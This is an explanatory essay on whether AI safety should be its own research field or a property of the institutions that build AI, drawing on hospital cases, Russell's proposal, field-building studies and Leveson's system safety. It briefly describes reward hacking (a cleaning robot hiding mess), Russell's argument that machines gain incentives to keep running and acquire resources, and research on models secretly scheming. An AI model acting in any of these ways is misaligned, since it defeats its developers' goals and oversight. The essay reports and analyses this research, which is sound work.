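# Whether AI safety should be a separate technical field or a property of the institutions that build AI

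## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers never wanted. People disagree over where this work belongs. Some think AI safety depends mainly on whether the organisations that build AI have incentives, habits and outside checks that lead people to notice problems and act on them. Others think it raises hard technical problems of its own, which need specialists and a research community to train them. Companies have to choose some arrangement in the meantime. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put its safety and research teams under one leader (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, 2026).

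### Property, team and field

People in this dispute often make three different claims together. The *property claim* is that safety is a system property, meaning a feature of the parts, people and rules working together that nobody can determine by examining any one part. The *team claim* is that a company should not have a safety team, meaning a group whose assigned job is safety, and should leave safety to the people who build the product. The *field claim* is that there should be no separate safety field, meaning a research community devoted to preventing harm from AI, with its own problems, venues, funders and careers.

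The property claim, that safety belongs to the whole organisation, does not imply that a safety department is a mistake or that a safety discipline probably is. Both inferences are easy to make because the claim suggests that safety is everyone's job, but an ordinary hospital is a counterexample to each.

Suppose a patient receives ten times the intended dose of a painkiller. The doctor correctly ordered 5 milligrams an hour. The pharmacy had run out of its usual syringes, whose solution contains 1 milligram per millilitre, and sent a correctly labelled solution containing 10. The nurse typed 5 into the pump, as she does every day, but the pump counts millilitres. Nobody would find the fault by examining the doctor's order, the syringe or the pump on its own, so the property claim is true for this harm. But a near miss on another ward the week before probably looked like one nurse's slip,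 and would keep looking like one until somebody collected the reports. That person may well need to work in a patient-safety office with the authority to withdraw the syringes, and the office will do better if its staff trained in a discipline that has studied dosing errors across many hospitals. In that case the team claim and the field claim are both false.

For infection from a dirty scalpel, the property claim is false, because sterility belongs to the scalpel and a laboratory can test for it without knowing anything about the ward. One hospital might do best by letting each surgical team clean and check its own instruments, using methods that infection specialists worked out in their own journals. For that hospital, the team claim is true and the field claim is false. Another might do best with a central sterilising department that can hold back a tray, and whose staff apply ordinary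 microbiology and need no field of their own. In that case, the field claim is true and the team claim is false.

In health care, the word "safety" is used in two of these senses. *What Exactly Is Patient Safety?* (2008), a chapter in a volume from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines patient safety as both a discipline that applies safety science to health care and an attribute of health care systems. *Profiling and Mapping Quality Improvement and Patient Safety Research Frameworks* repeats both senses and lists the tasks that the World Health Organization set for researchers in the early 2000s: measure harm, understand its causes, identify locally affordable solutions, evaluate them, and turn the evidence into safer care. This work does not make a ward safe by itself, but it would probably not get done without specialists.

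Some of the strongest supporters of the property claim about AI also want specialists. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, holds that safety makes sense only at the level of a whole system, but also calls for building a system safety discipline. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, share his view of what safety is and recommend dedicated high-level roles for safety staff. They all object to the current AI safety field because they think it focuses too much on models, which is consistent with wanting a better field.

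Researchers disagree about what the field of AI safety includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use "field" for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers inquiring into a subject, and note that a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with, and whom governments treat as experts. They compare three definitions of AI safety. They defend the widest, which includes every research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The second covers only or mainly catastrophes from future systems, and the third covers only work that uses the methods of safety engineering. Under the widest definition, a sociologist who studies why engineers keep quiet about faults belongs to the field as fully as someone who studies the inside of a model, and the complaint that the field ignores institutions is about its priorities rather than its existence.

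### Alignment, frontier developers, culture and authority

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* uses a more demanding definition, which is making AI act in accordance with human values. In either sense, alignment is narrower than safety. A system that faithfully serves its user can do damage if the user wants it to. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) may also be unsafe because of their incentives and their influence on one another, even if each agent complies with its rules.

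A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few of them because training these models is so expensive. According to an article in Transformer, training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Universities cannot afford that, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in the same article that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to work on the best models. So one person can belong to both the safety field and a company's safety team, which may be part of why people confuse the two.

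*Safety culture* means the shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention safety gets when it conflicts with schedule or cost. Hospital researchers define it similarly; *Solicitude toward artificial intelligence among health care providers* refers to the shared values, beliefs and norms that influence how staff behave toward patient safety. The idea has also reached the courts. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has accused OpenAI of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something that managers can install. It grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. A good safety culture makes it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior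 pilot's decision stands only if the organisation has decided in advance to accept the short-term loss.

That decision is a matter of authority rather than culture. *Independent authority* means a person or body that can stop work on safety grounds and does not answer to those responsible for delivery. Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, set up a system for staff to "stop the line", an idea from factory assembly lines. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade* records the worry that mistakes were so common that the hospital would never get the line started again. Staff in such a system meet only the first part of the definition, because they can stop the line but still work for the people whose output they interrupt. An outside adviser who can publish criticism but cannot halt anything meets only the second.

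### Reasons to integrate and reasons to separate

One argument for integration is timing. People who join a project at the end can add a filter or argue for a delay, while people present at the design stage can sometimes remove the hazard altogether. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a similar reason for the company's merger, saying he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Another argument is that engineers who maintain a system every day see small irregularities that may never reach a specialist in a separate department. A third is that a safety department gives everyone else an excuse to neglect safety. Kroll and colleagues report that high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long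 periods with very few serious accidents, tend to spread responsibility for safety widely while making it clear who decides.

Researchers in a separate field who talk mostly to each other can also mistake their consensus for truth. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle language, have complained that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods.

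The plainest argument for a separate field is that safety work requires deep expertise. *Safety I to Safety II*, a comment on patient safety research, describes applying ergonomics, sociology and other disciplines to a hospital as "neither intuitive nor direct", and expects future practitioners to need formal training and certification. An engineer who works on safety only in spare hours will not reach that level. Separation also protects time and money. When a project runs late, managers often cut into safety margins to catch up, and it is harder for them to take resources from a group with its own budget and staff. A separate team may also be freer to object. The Next Web notes that critics of mergers like OpenAI's argue that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. A separate field can similarly protect work on an unpopular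 question. By Krueger's account, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, and anyone who needed their approval would have had trouble working on it.

Separation does not guarantee the freedom to say no. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a group member is told to play devil's advocate, which has limited effect when the dissent is not authentic or the others treat it as a procedural exercise. They argue that a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. A company can withhold all of these from a separate team. It could also grant most of them to people who work among the engineers, for instance by letting them report to the board, but whether such people would stay independent after a few years of working closely with the engineers is an open question.

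### What evidence could bear on each claim

The property claim is partly a matter of definition. Kroll and colleagues count incentives, cultural beliefs and political-economic forces as parts of an AI system, and it is hard to imagine an accident that would fall outside a system that wide. The version worth testing is about how much the harm changes when the model stays the same and the organisation around it changes. An accident in which every part met its specification is evidence for the claim, while a harm that disappears wherever someone repairs one part is evidence against it. Experiments are also possible, at least with software. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) treats groups of AI agents as small model institutions, with their structure as the variable. One question is whether the agents fabricate less when the design restricts what information each can see. Researchers can log every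 message in such a group, whereas investigators of a human company have to reconstruct much of what happened from testimony. The paper acknowledges that results from such groups would still need checking in the field.

Testing the team claim would mean comparing companies that arrange safety work differently, or one company before and after it reorganises. The comparison would cover when safety staff first saw a design, how often they objected, and what happened next. The existence of a safety team is weak evidence, because a company can keep one for show. Doing so is a form of *safetywashing*, which means presenting ordinary capability work, or weak precautions, as progress on safety. Records of how safety staff were involved would be better evidence, but they are mostly private, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that audits of organisational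 safety are not common in AI. Companies also seldom change one thing at a time, so a before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of the new structure with those of other changes, such as a departing leader or a new product. No one will randomly assign companies to structures. Patient safety research has the same limitation, and *Safety I to Safety II* accepts that much of its evidence must come from qualitative research and non-randomised comparisons.

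Judging whether AI safety should be a separate field requires guessing what would have happened without one. The case for a separate field would be stronger if it took up problems nobody had worked on before, or developed methods that engineers outside it later adopted. The case would be weaker if the field rediscovered old results or produced findings that outsiders cannot reproduce.

The most obvious test, counting accidents, works badly for a company whose main concern is a rare catastrophe. Hospitals can use it because avoidable harm is common there; *What Exactly Is Patient Safety?* gives the high prevalence of such harm as the reason the discipline exists. If a company's chance of a serious accident is *p* each year, independent of other years, its chance of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A careful company with a 1% chance a year will get through ten years without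 an accident about 90% of the time, and a company five times as dangerous will do so about 60% of the time. An observer who began by thinking a company equally likely to be the careful one or the dangerous one should therefore, after ten years without an accident, raise the probability that it is the careful one only from 50% to about 60%.

By the same formula, *n* years without an incident rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 3/*n*. Showing that the risk is below 1% a year would take about 300 years. Pooling data from several companies helps less than it seems to, because the calculation assumes that the companies are alike and that one year resembles the next. Frontier developers replace their models too often for that, so last year's record may be evidence about a system that the company no longer runs.

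Years without accidents can also make an organisation less safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for an organisation coming to accept a degraded state as normal because it has had no visible consequences so far. The risk then rises while the accident count stays at zero, so it is better to track things that occur more often, such as near misses, overruled objections and weeks that a known fault stays open. These records also need careful interpretation, because a company whose staff trust it enough to report their mistakes will have more near misses on file than one whose staff keep quiet.

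## How AI safety became a research field of its own

### Stuart Russell's proposal

Around 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, began arguing that safety should be part of what "AI" means. He published an essay, *Of myths and moonshine*, on the website Edge in November 2014, and set out the argument step by step in the slides of a lecture, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*.

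Russell asks what happens if AI researchers succeed in their aim, which they understood as building intelligent systems, the more intelligent the better. He thinks competence is enough to cause trouble, and does not expect machines to become malevolent. A competent machine chooses the actions that best serve its objective, and people are bad at writing objectives down. If the objective leaves out something people value, the best policy often pushes that thing to an extreme, because the loss does not count against the policy. Almost any objective also gives the machine a reason to keep itself running and to acquire money and computing power, since both improve its chance of success.

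If that is right, "better AI" under the old definition can mean AI that is better at pursuing something its makers did not want. Russell concluded that researchers had defined their goal wrongly and should aim for "provably beneficial" AI. He wrote that solving this problem should be "an intrinsic part of the field", as containment is in fusion research, and called this common sense, not "Ethics of AI". He was answering people who took him for a Luddite, and nobody suspects a physicist who works on containment of trying to stop fusion. Sophos News (2015) reported that he wanted students to learn to think about human values the way fusion researchers think about containment. The announcement for one of his lectures, reproduced in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015), promised "a fundamental reorientation of the field".

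His proposal concerns how engineers design systems as well as what they call their work. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), Russell gave the example of software that labels photographs. Engineers usually train it to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats all mistakes as equal, even though some are far worse than others, as when Google's software labelled a human being as a gorilla. People use about 20,000 visual categories, so there are about 400 million ways to mistake one for another, and nobody has written down how bad each mistake would be. An engineer could finish the software first and then add a filter for the worst labels. Russell instead wanted uncertainty about how bad each mistake would be built into the learning algorithm, which a safety specialist could not do after training, so that the software would decline to label some images and ask about others.

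Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made a similar argument about bridges. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast, Kohli thinks that making AI robust is no more a side project than keeping a bridge standing is in bridge design. According to the same summary, Russell has suggested that people could perhaps stop using the phrase "AI safety research" if Kohli is right. A transcript posted by Bensinger in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* gives a shorter version of Kohli's view, which is that problems of alignment and robustness turn up throughout the development of machine learning systems, so everyone in the field has to give them some attention. This view is compatible with a few people giving these problems their full attention, and DeepMind itself had a technical safety team at the time.

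### How far the comparisons hold

In a fusion reactor, containment means keeping extremely hot plasma away from the walls. If it fails, the plasma cools and the reaction stops, so no fusion physicist needs persuading to work on it. A fission reactor, by contrast, can generate electricity for years without a containment building. AI is more like fusion if a badly aligned system is useless, and more like fission if such a system can still be useful.

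Russell said in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that companies have a huge economic incentive to get values right, because people would stop buying household robots if one or two cooked the family cat for dinner. His argument is plausible for failures that customers see early and can trace to the product, but much less so for a system that works well until it is capable enough to do serious damage, which was the case that worried him most. He told the Carnegie Council that the usual way of building AI is poor engineering because "the more we succeed at it the worse it gets."

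Bridges are a harder case for him than fusion, because a badly designed bridge can stand for a while. Civil engineers did make safety part of bridge-building, but they did so slowly and learned much of what they know from collapses. When the Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in 1879 with a train on it, the inquiry heard that its designer had made no special allowance for wind. British engineers then began designing to an explicit wind load. After wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, engineers made wind-tunnel tests routine for suspension bridge designs. Engineers today can also face a lawsuit or lose their licence for ignoring design codes. AI researchers in 2014 had no comparable codes or record of failures.

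Civil engineering also employs more "bridge not falling down" engineers than the comparison suggests, including specialists in wind, soil and metal fatigue. In Britain, a separate team checks the designs of major bridges before construction. Safety is central to every bridge engineer's work partly because specialists worked out the loads and someone outside the design team can reject the drawings. The analogy therefore supports Russell's claim that safety belongs inside the discipline, but it doesn't support doing without specialists.

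Designers can also know less about a program that rewrites itself than about a bridge or an air traffic control program. Russell told Quanta Magazine how engineers might prove that an air traffic control program will never let two aircraft collide. They write down a conservative description of the physical world, for instance the range within which an aircraft can accelerate, and prove the theorem for everything inside that range. The theorem holds for real aircraft as long as they stay inside it. Design loads do a similar job for bridges, although Russell observed in a later interview, on unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 40*, that bridges "don't think and participate and act in our democracy". He had conceded to Quanta that nobody knew how to define such a range for a program that rewrites itself in response to experience. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program,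 whether it will eventually stop. If a system could turn itself into any program, no general method could prove all its successors safe, so a proof would need some limit on what the system can become.

Russell had described how a mature discipline works, but AI in 2014 was not one, partly because it lacked professional authority. The founding document of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for AI researchers, commits it to promoting the beneficial use of AI. Yet Russell told the Carnegie Council that he and others had spent quite a few years trying to get the association to take a position on autonomous weapons, and had found it very difficult to get it to take any step at all. A discipline whose main society is this reluctant to take a position is unlikely to accept responsibility for safety just because a prominent member redefines the discipline's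 goal.

### The open letter and the research agenda

In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter and was the first to sign it. According to Quanta Magazine, the letter asked researchers to look beyond making AI more powerful and recommended more research on making it "robust and beneficial". One line reads, "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Thousands of people signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The letter was addressed to all AI researchers and did not call for a new discipline. But by the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for funds from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had also signed, to work on "keeping artificial intelligence beneficial". People who win grants for a subject tend to hire students for it and become known for it, so the funding gave some researchers a reason to specialise in safety.

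The worries were older. Transformer traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the thought experiment of a machine that pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else. Russell was the best-known advocate of making safety part of ordinary AI, but in 2016 he founded a centre devoted to it, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, presumably because ordinary AI departments were not doing the work.

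*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI and two universities, turned these worries into a research programme. It covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrates five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot.

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
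- **Reward hacking.** The robot gets its reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot cannot ask its owner about every object on the floor, so it has to learn from a few answers that it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a dropped phone.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
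- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, link three of these problems to older fears: side effects to Bostrom's paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the question of how people could supervise something more intelligent than themselves. A student could now study reward hacking in a small simulated world, publish at an ordinary machine learning conference, and hold any opinion or none about superintelligence. But questions entered the programme most easily if someone could restate them as machine learning problems, and it is hard to do that with the question of who in a company may delay a launch. Some critics regard this bias towards machine learning problems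 as the field's basic mistake.

The choice of name was also partly strategic, according to David Krueger, the Montreal professor who said that academics had dismissed alignment as fringe. In a newsletter post, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he recalls that people worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern more respectable by including problems such as self-driving car crashes. He cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. This is one insider's recollection, presented as his own view, but the later events he describes are consistent with it. The label attracted people who did not share the original worry, and those who did popularised "AI existential safety" to counter the dilution that had seemed useful a few years earlier. When Krueger was a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, the other research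 director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher.

### A community with its own institutions

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe the AI safety field as an epistemic community, meaning a network of people who share moral convictions and a way of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examine web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get advice on a career reducing it, enter a competition, and then write papers for the people who run the forum. They trace the community's founding ideas to the study of existential risk and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has.

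Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with ties to effective altruism, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". The publication also reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Many researchers publish first on the forum LessWrong. A more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people whom existing members trust, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. Krueger once listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual machine learning venues, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

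There are good reasons for some of this separation. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time for someone studying the newest models. Researchers who don't need an AI company's permission to publish can also avoid company review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that lawyers and communications staff closely reviewed research before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

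The drawback is that the people who check a result often share a funder, a city and a set of expectations with the people who produced it. The magazine Transformer quotes researchers who compare work on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own ends, with 1970s experiments that seemed to show apes learning language. These researchers point out that most of the scheming papers came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed that very powerful AI might come soon, and who may therefore over-interpret what a model does. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which, if anything, makes the magazine's criticism of the community more credible.

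Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research and found a great deal of work on practical problems in current systems, such as making models robust to hostile inputs or finding out how they reach their outputs. They argue that tying AI safety to existential risk drives away researchers who care about safety but doubt the existential risk. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, note that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh trace the field's roots to systems engineering and safety science, which are much older than Yudkowsky's institute. This account and that of Ahmed and colleagues can both be accurate, because Ahmed and colleagues studied places where a particular community gathers, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied a literature open to anyone who passes review.

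### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and transparency, mostly in systems already in use. They began with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The number of papers per year rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Overall, 44.6% of the papers had only safety keywords, 45.9% had only ethics keywords, and 9.5% had both.

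They then built a network of 4,564 authors, linking those who had written papers together and excluding anyone with only one paper. Of the collaborations, 83.1% stayed within safety or within ethics. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%.

These three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation uses two groups, with about 47% of links joining two safety authors, 36% joining two ethics authors, and 17% joining one of each. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to group, about half of the links would have stayed within a group, so 83% shows a strong preference for co-authors from the same group. But by Roytburg and Miller's count, 51% of the 4,564 authors had published on both sides or written mixed papers. A calculation with two groups has to leave these people out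 or assign each of them to a side, so "over 80%" probably makes the two camps look more clearly separated than they are.

The study's abstract also claims that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the communities, but the detailed results are about authors. They show that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. Roytburg and Miller checked this by randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels over the same network, and the result is much less dramatic by that comparison.

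| Measure | Observed | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Most of the concentration remains when the labels are assigned at random. We would expect that in any network where a few people have very many co-authors, so it is weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics. The last row is better evidence, because people are harder to reach with the real labels than with random ones, though the difference is less than five percentage points.

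Roytburg and Miller suggest two disagreements that may keep the groups apart. Ethics researchers object that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. Researchers on the engineering side complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to implement in a model. A simpler explanation is that most researchers write with people in their own specialism. The study does not compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring subjects, such as computer vision and language processing, so it cannot show that this pair is unusually separate.

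The study's choice of conferences matters as much as its percentages in judging whether AI safety is a separate field. Nine of the twelve are general conferences on AI or language processing. The study excludes preprints, so it also misses researchers who publish only on forums. It shows a large body of safety research that is separate from ethics research but appears in the same proceedings as other AI work. This is closer to what Russell wanted than the accounts of an isolated community suggest.

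### Where the border of the field lies

The meaning of "safety" has widened as the field has grown. Fearnley and Habli call this concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual expansion of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It later came to cover milder behaviour (which Haslam calls vertical creep) and new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work (horizontal creep).

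Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the engineering discipline behind international standards for electronic and automotive systems. In that discipline, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. This definition contains a value judgement, since someone has to decide which risks are acceptable. Fearnley and Habli argue that in discussions of AI, the concept of safety has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include lesser harms to mental wellbeing. They think the expansion has both benefits and costs, and decline to say whether it is an improvement overall. Their comparison of the engineering definition with current usage is better evidence that the wider meanings exist than of how common they are.

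Fearnley and Habli describe existential risk as a late addition to an engineering idea, whereas Krueger remembers people who began with existential risk and added the engineering to gain respectability. Each account is probably right about a different group of people, and both groups now use the word "safety". An engineer who hears it may expect a standard to comply with, while someone who came through the forums may expect an argument about superintelligence.

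Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat the boundary of AI safety as a choice. They ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. Their widest definition covers all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Their answer would make research on bias, misinformation and privacy continuous with the topics that safety researchers have traditionally treated as central, and every project would compete for attention on its merits. A narrower definition lets a funder or government reject a project for addressing the wrong sort of harm, before anyone has asked how serious the harm is or whether the project would reduce it.

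Their proposal is attractive as a rule for funders, but it fits awkwardly with their own use of "field" to mean a recognisably cohesive community. The safety and ethics researchers in the co-authorship study belong to one field when grouped by aim, but their lack of cohesion makes them look more like two. Defining them as one field will not make them read each other's work or write papers together, although it might change who sits on the committees that distribute money.

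### What greater capability fixes by itself

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as AI safety research, some of it might be ordinary AI research with a different label. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined many language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on a safety benchmark.

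The measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the last two swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

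Scores on several well-known safety benchmarks had correlations of roughly 0.8 with models' general capability. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests whether it can predict common moral judgements. A company that trained a more capable model would usually do better on both, and could report the improvement as progress on safety without having done any safety work. Scores on tests of social bias were much more weakly correlated with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were markedly less safe because they knew more.

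The result sometimes depended on how researchers measured a property. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, depends on both how well calibrated a model is and how often it knows the answer. Brier scores correlated very strongly with capability, while a measure of calibration error alone hardly correlated with it at all. A laboratory could therefore report steady progress on calibration or almost none, depending on which measure it chose. Roytburg and Miller cite the paper as a criticism of alignment researchers who treat benchmark scores as stand-ins for moral standards.

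The finding supports Russell up to a point. If truthfulness improves as models become more capable, it resembles containment in fusion, and the people building the model have good reason to work on it. A separate field adds little there and may give ordinary product development undeserved credit as safety work. For properties that don't improve with capability, or get worse, the same data favor a separate field. Those problems can't be expected to disappear with the next model, so someone needs the time and money to work on them directly. Ren and colleagues likewise recommended that safety researchers concentrate on properties that capability does not already predict.

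A low correlation is not enough to justify a research programme, though. A benchmark that measured only noise would also have a correlation near zero. The correlations describe the models that existed in 2024 and could change as training methods change. They may also be confounded, since the companies with the most capable models can also afford the most safety training.

A high correlation also doesn't prove that the safety field contributed nothing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards the outputs that people prefer when they compare them. It came partly from researchers working on alignment, including two who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and companies then adopted it because it made chatbots more useful. Because the method is now standard, a benchmark that rewards the behaviour it produces looks like a test of ordinary capability.

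## The argument that safety belongs to systems and institutions, not models

Every benchmark described so far scores a model. Some researchers think no such score could show that an AI system is safe, however good the test, because safety is not a property of models. The oldest form of this argument predates modern AI and comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has written about software and accidents since the 1980s.

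### Reliable parts and unsafe wholes

Engineers used to explain most accidents as chains of failures, such as a stuck valve that lets pressure rise until a tank bursts. They tried to break the chain by making each part less likely to fail or by adding a spare. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson argues that this approach confuses reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it will probably meet its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably deliver its product for years while leaking poison into the land around it. Making a part more reliable can also make a system less safe. A stronger tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so it does more damage.

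Leveson argues that parts can all meet their specifications and still cause an accident together, because someone wrote the wrong specification or because the parts interact in a way nobody foresaw. Reliable parts are therefore not sufficient for safety, and they are not necessary either, since something else in the system can make up for an unreliable part. For example, an operator who prevents an explosion by ignoring the written procedure has been unreliable but has kept the plant safe. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of systems and that people have to control it at that level.

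One of her examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The ship normally worked another route, and the ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper car deck, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the bow doors, was asleep in his cabin. The first officer was supposed to stay until the doors were closed, but he had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the timetable, as officers often did. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light for them. When water came in, it ran freely across the car deck, which the designers had left undivided so that vehicles could drive on and off easily.

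Leveson presents the people who planned the ship, the harbour and the timetable as making reasonable decisions on the information they had. That may be fair, but a sleeping crewman is a failed component, and a light in the wheelhouse would probably have saved the ship. On the other hand, a sister ship had made the same crossing safely with her doors open a few years earlier, so open doors alone were not enough to sink a ferry. The case is good evidence that separate departments can create a danger none of them sees, but weaker evidence that accidents can happen when every part works. The imaginary hospital overdose illustrates that second point more clearly, because the order, the syringe and the pump were all as specified.

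Even if both halves of the argument are true, safety may still depend heavily on the parts. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but quitting is still the best thing a smoker can do to avoid it. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) accepts that many losses still result from component failures and presents her method as an extension of the older ones. Anyone who wants to use her work against research on AI models needs the further premise that the models are already good enough or that improving them will not help.

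### Running the control loop on a hospital's AI

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A *controller*, which can be a person, a program or a management team, takes a *control action*, such as opening a valve. The action changes a *process*, such as a chemical reaction. *Feedback* from the process, such as a pressure reading, updates the controller's picture of the process, which Leveson calls the *process model*. The controller uses this model to choose the next action. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four ways a control action can be unsafe: the controller fails to take an action that safety requires, takes a dangerous one, acts too early or too late, or stops too soon or continues too long. Accidents often happen because the process model is wrong, which leads a sensible controller to do the wrong thing.

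The same loop applies higher up, where a plant manager controls the operators and a regulator controls the plant. Leveson sorts the causes of an accident into three levels. The lowest is the event itself, such as an explosion. The middle level covers the conditions that produced it, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who missed a reading. The highest covers the reasons those conditions existed, including complacency, production pressure and poor reporting. She expects work on the highest level to bring the most benefit, because a cause there can contribute to many accidents, while an event is usually specific to one. She also measures risk by how well the controls keep a system within its safety limits, rather than by how often parts fail.

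Roel Dobbe applied these ideas to AI in a handbook chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and used them again in February 2025 to criticise the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had just published. That report's glossary defines safety as the property of avoiding harmful outputs, and a system as one or more models plus components such as filters and user interfaces. Dobbe objects that these definitions leave out users, operators and their working instructions, and therefore also remedies such as better training, a change of protocol or a ban. He gives an AI example for each half of Leveson's argument. Facial recognition that works perfectly can help a government persecute a minority. A weather model that is sometimes wrong does little harm in aviation, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

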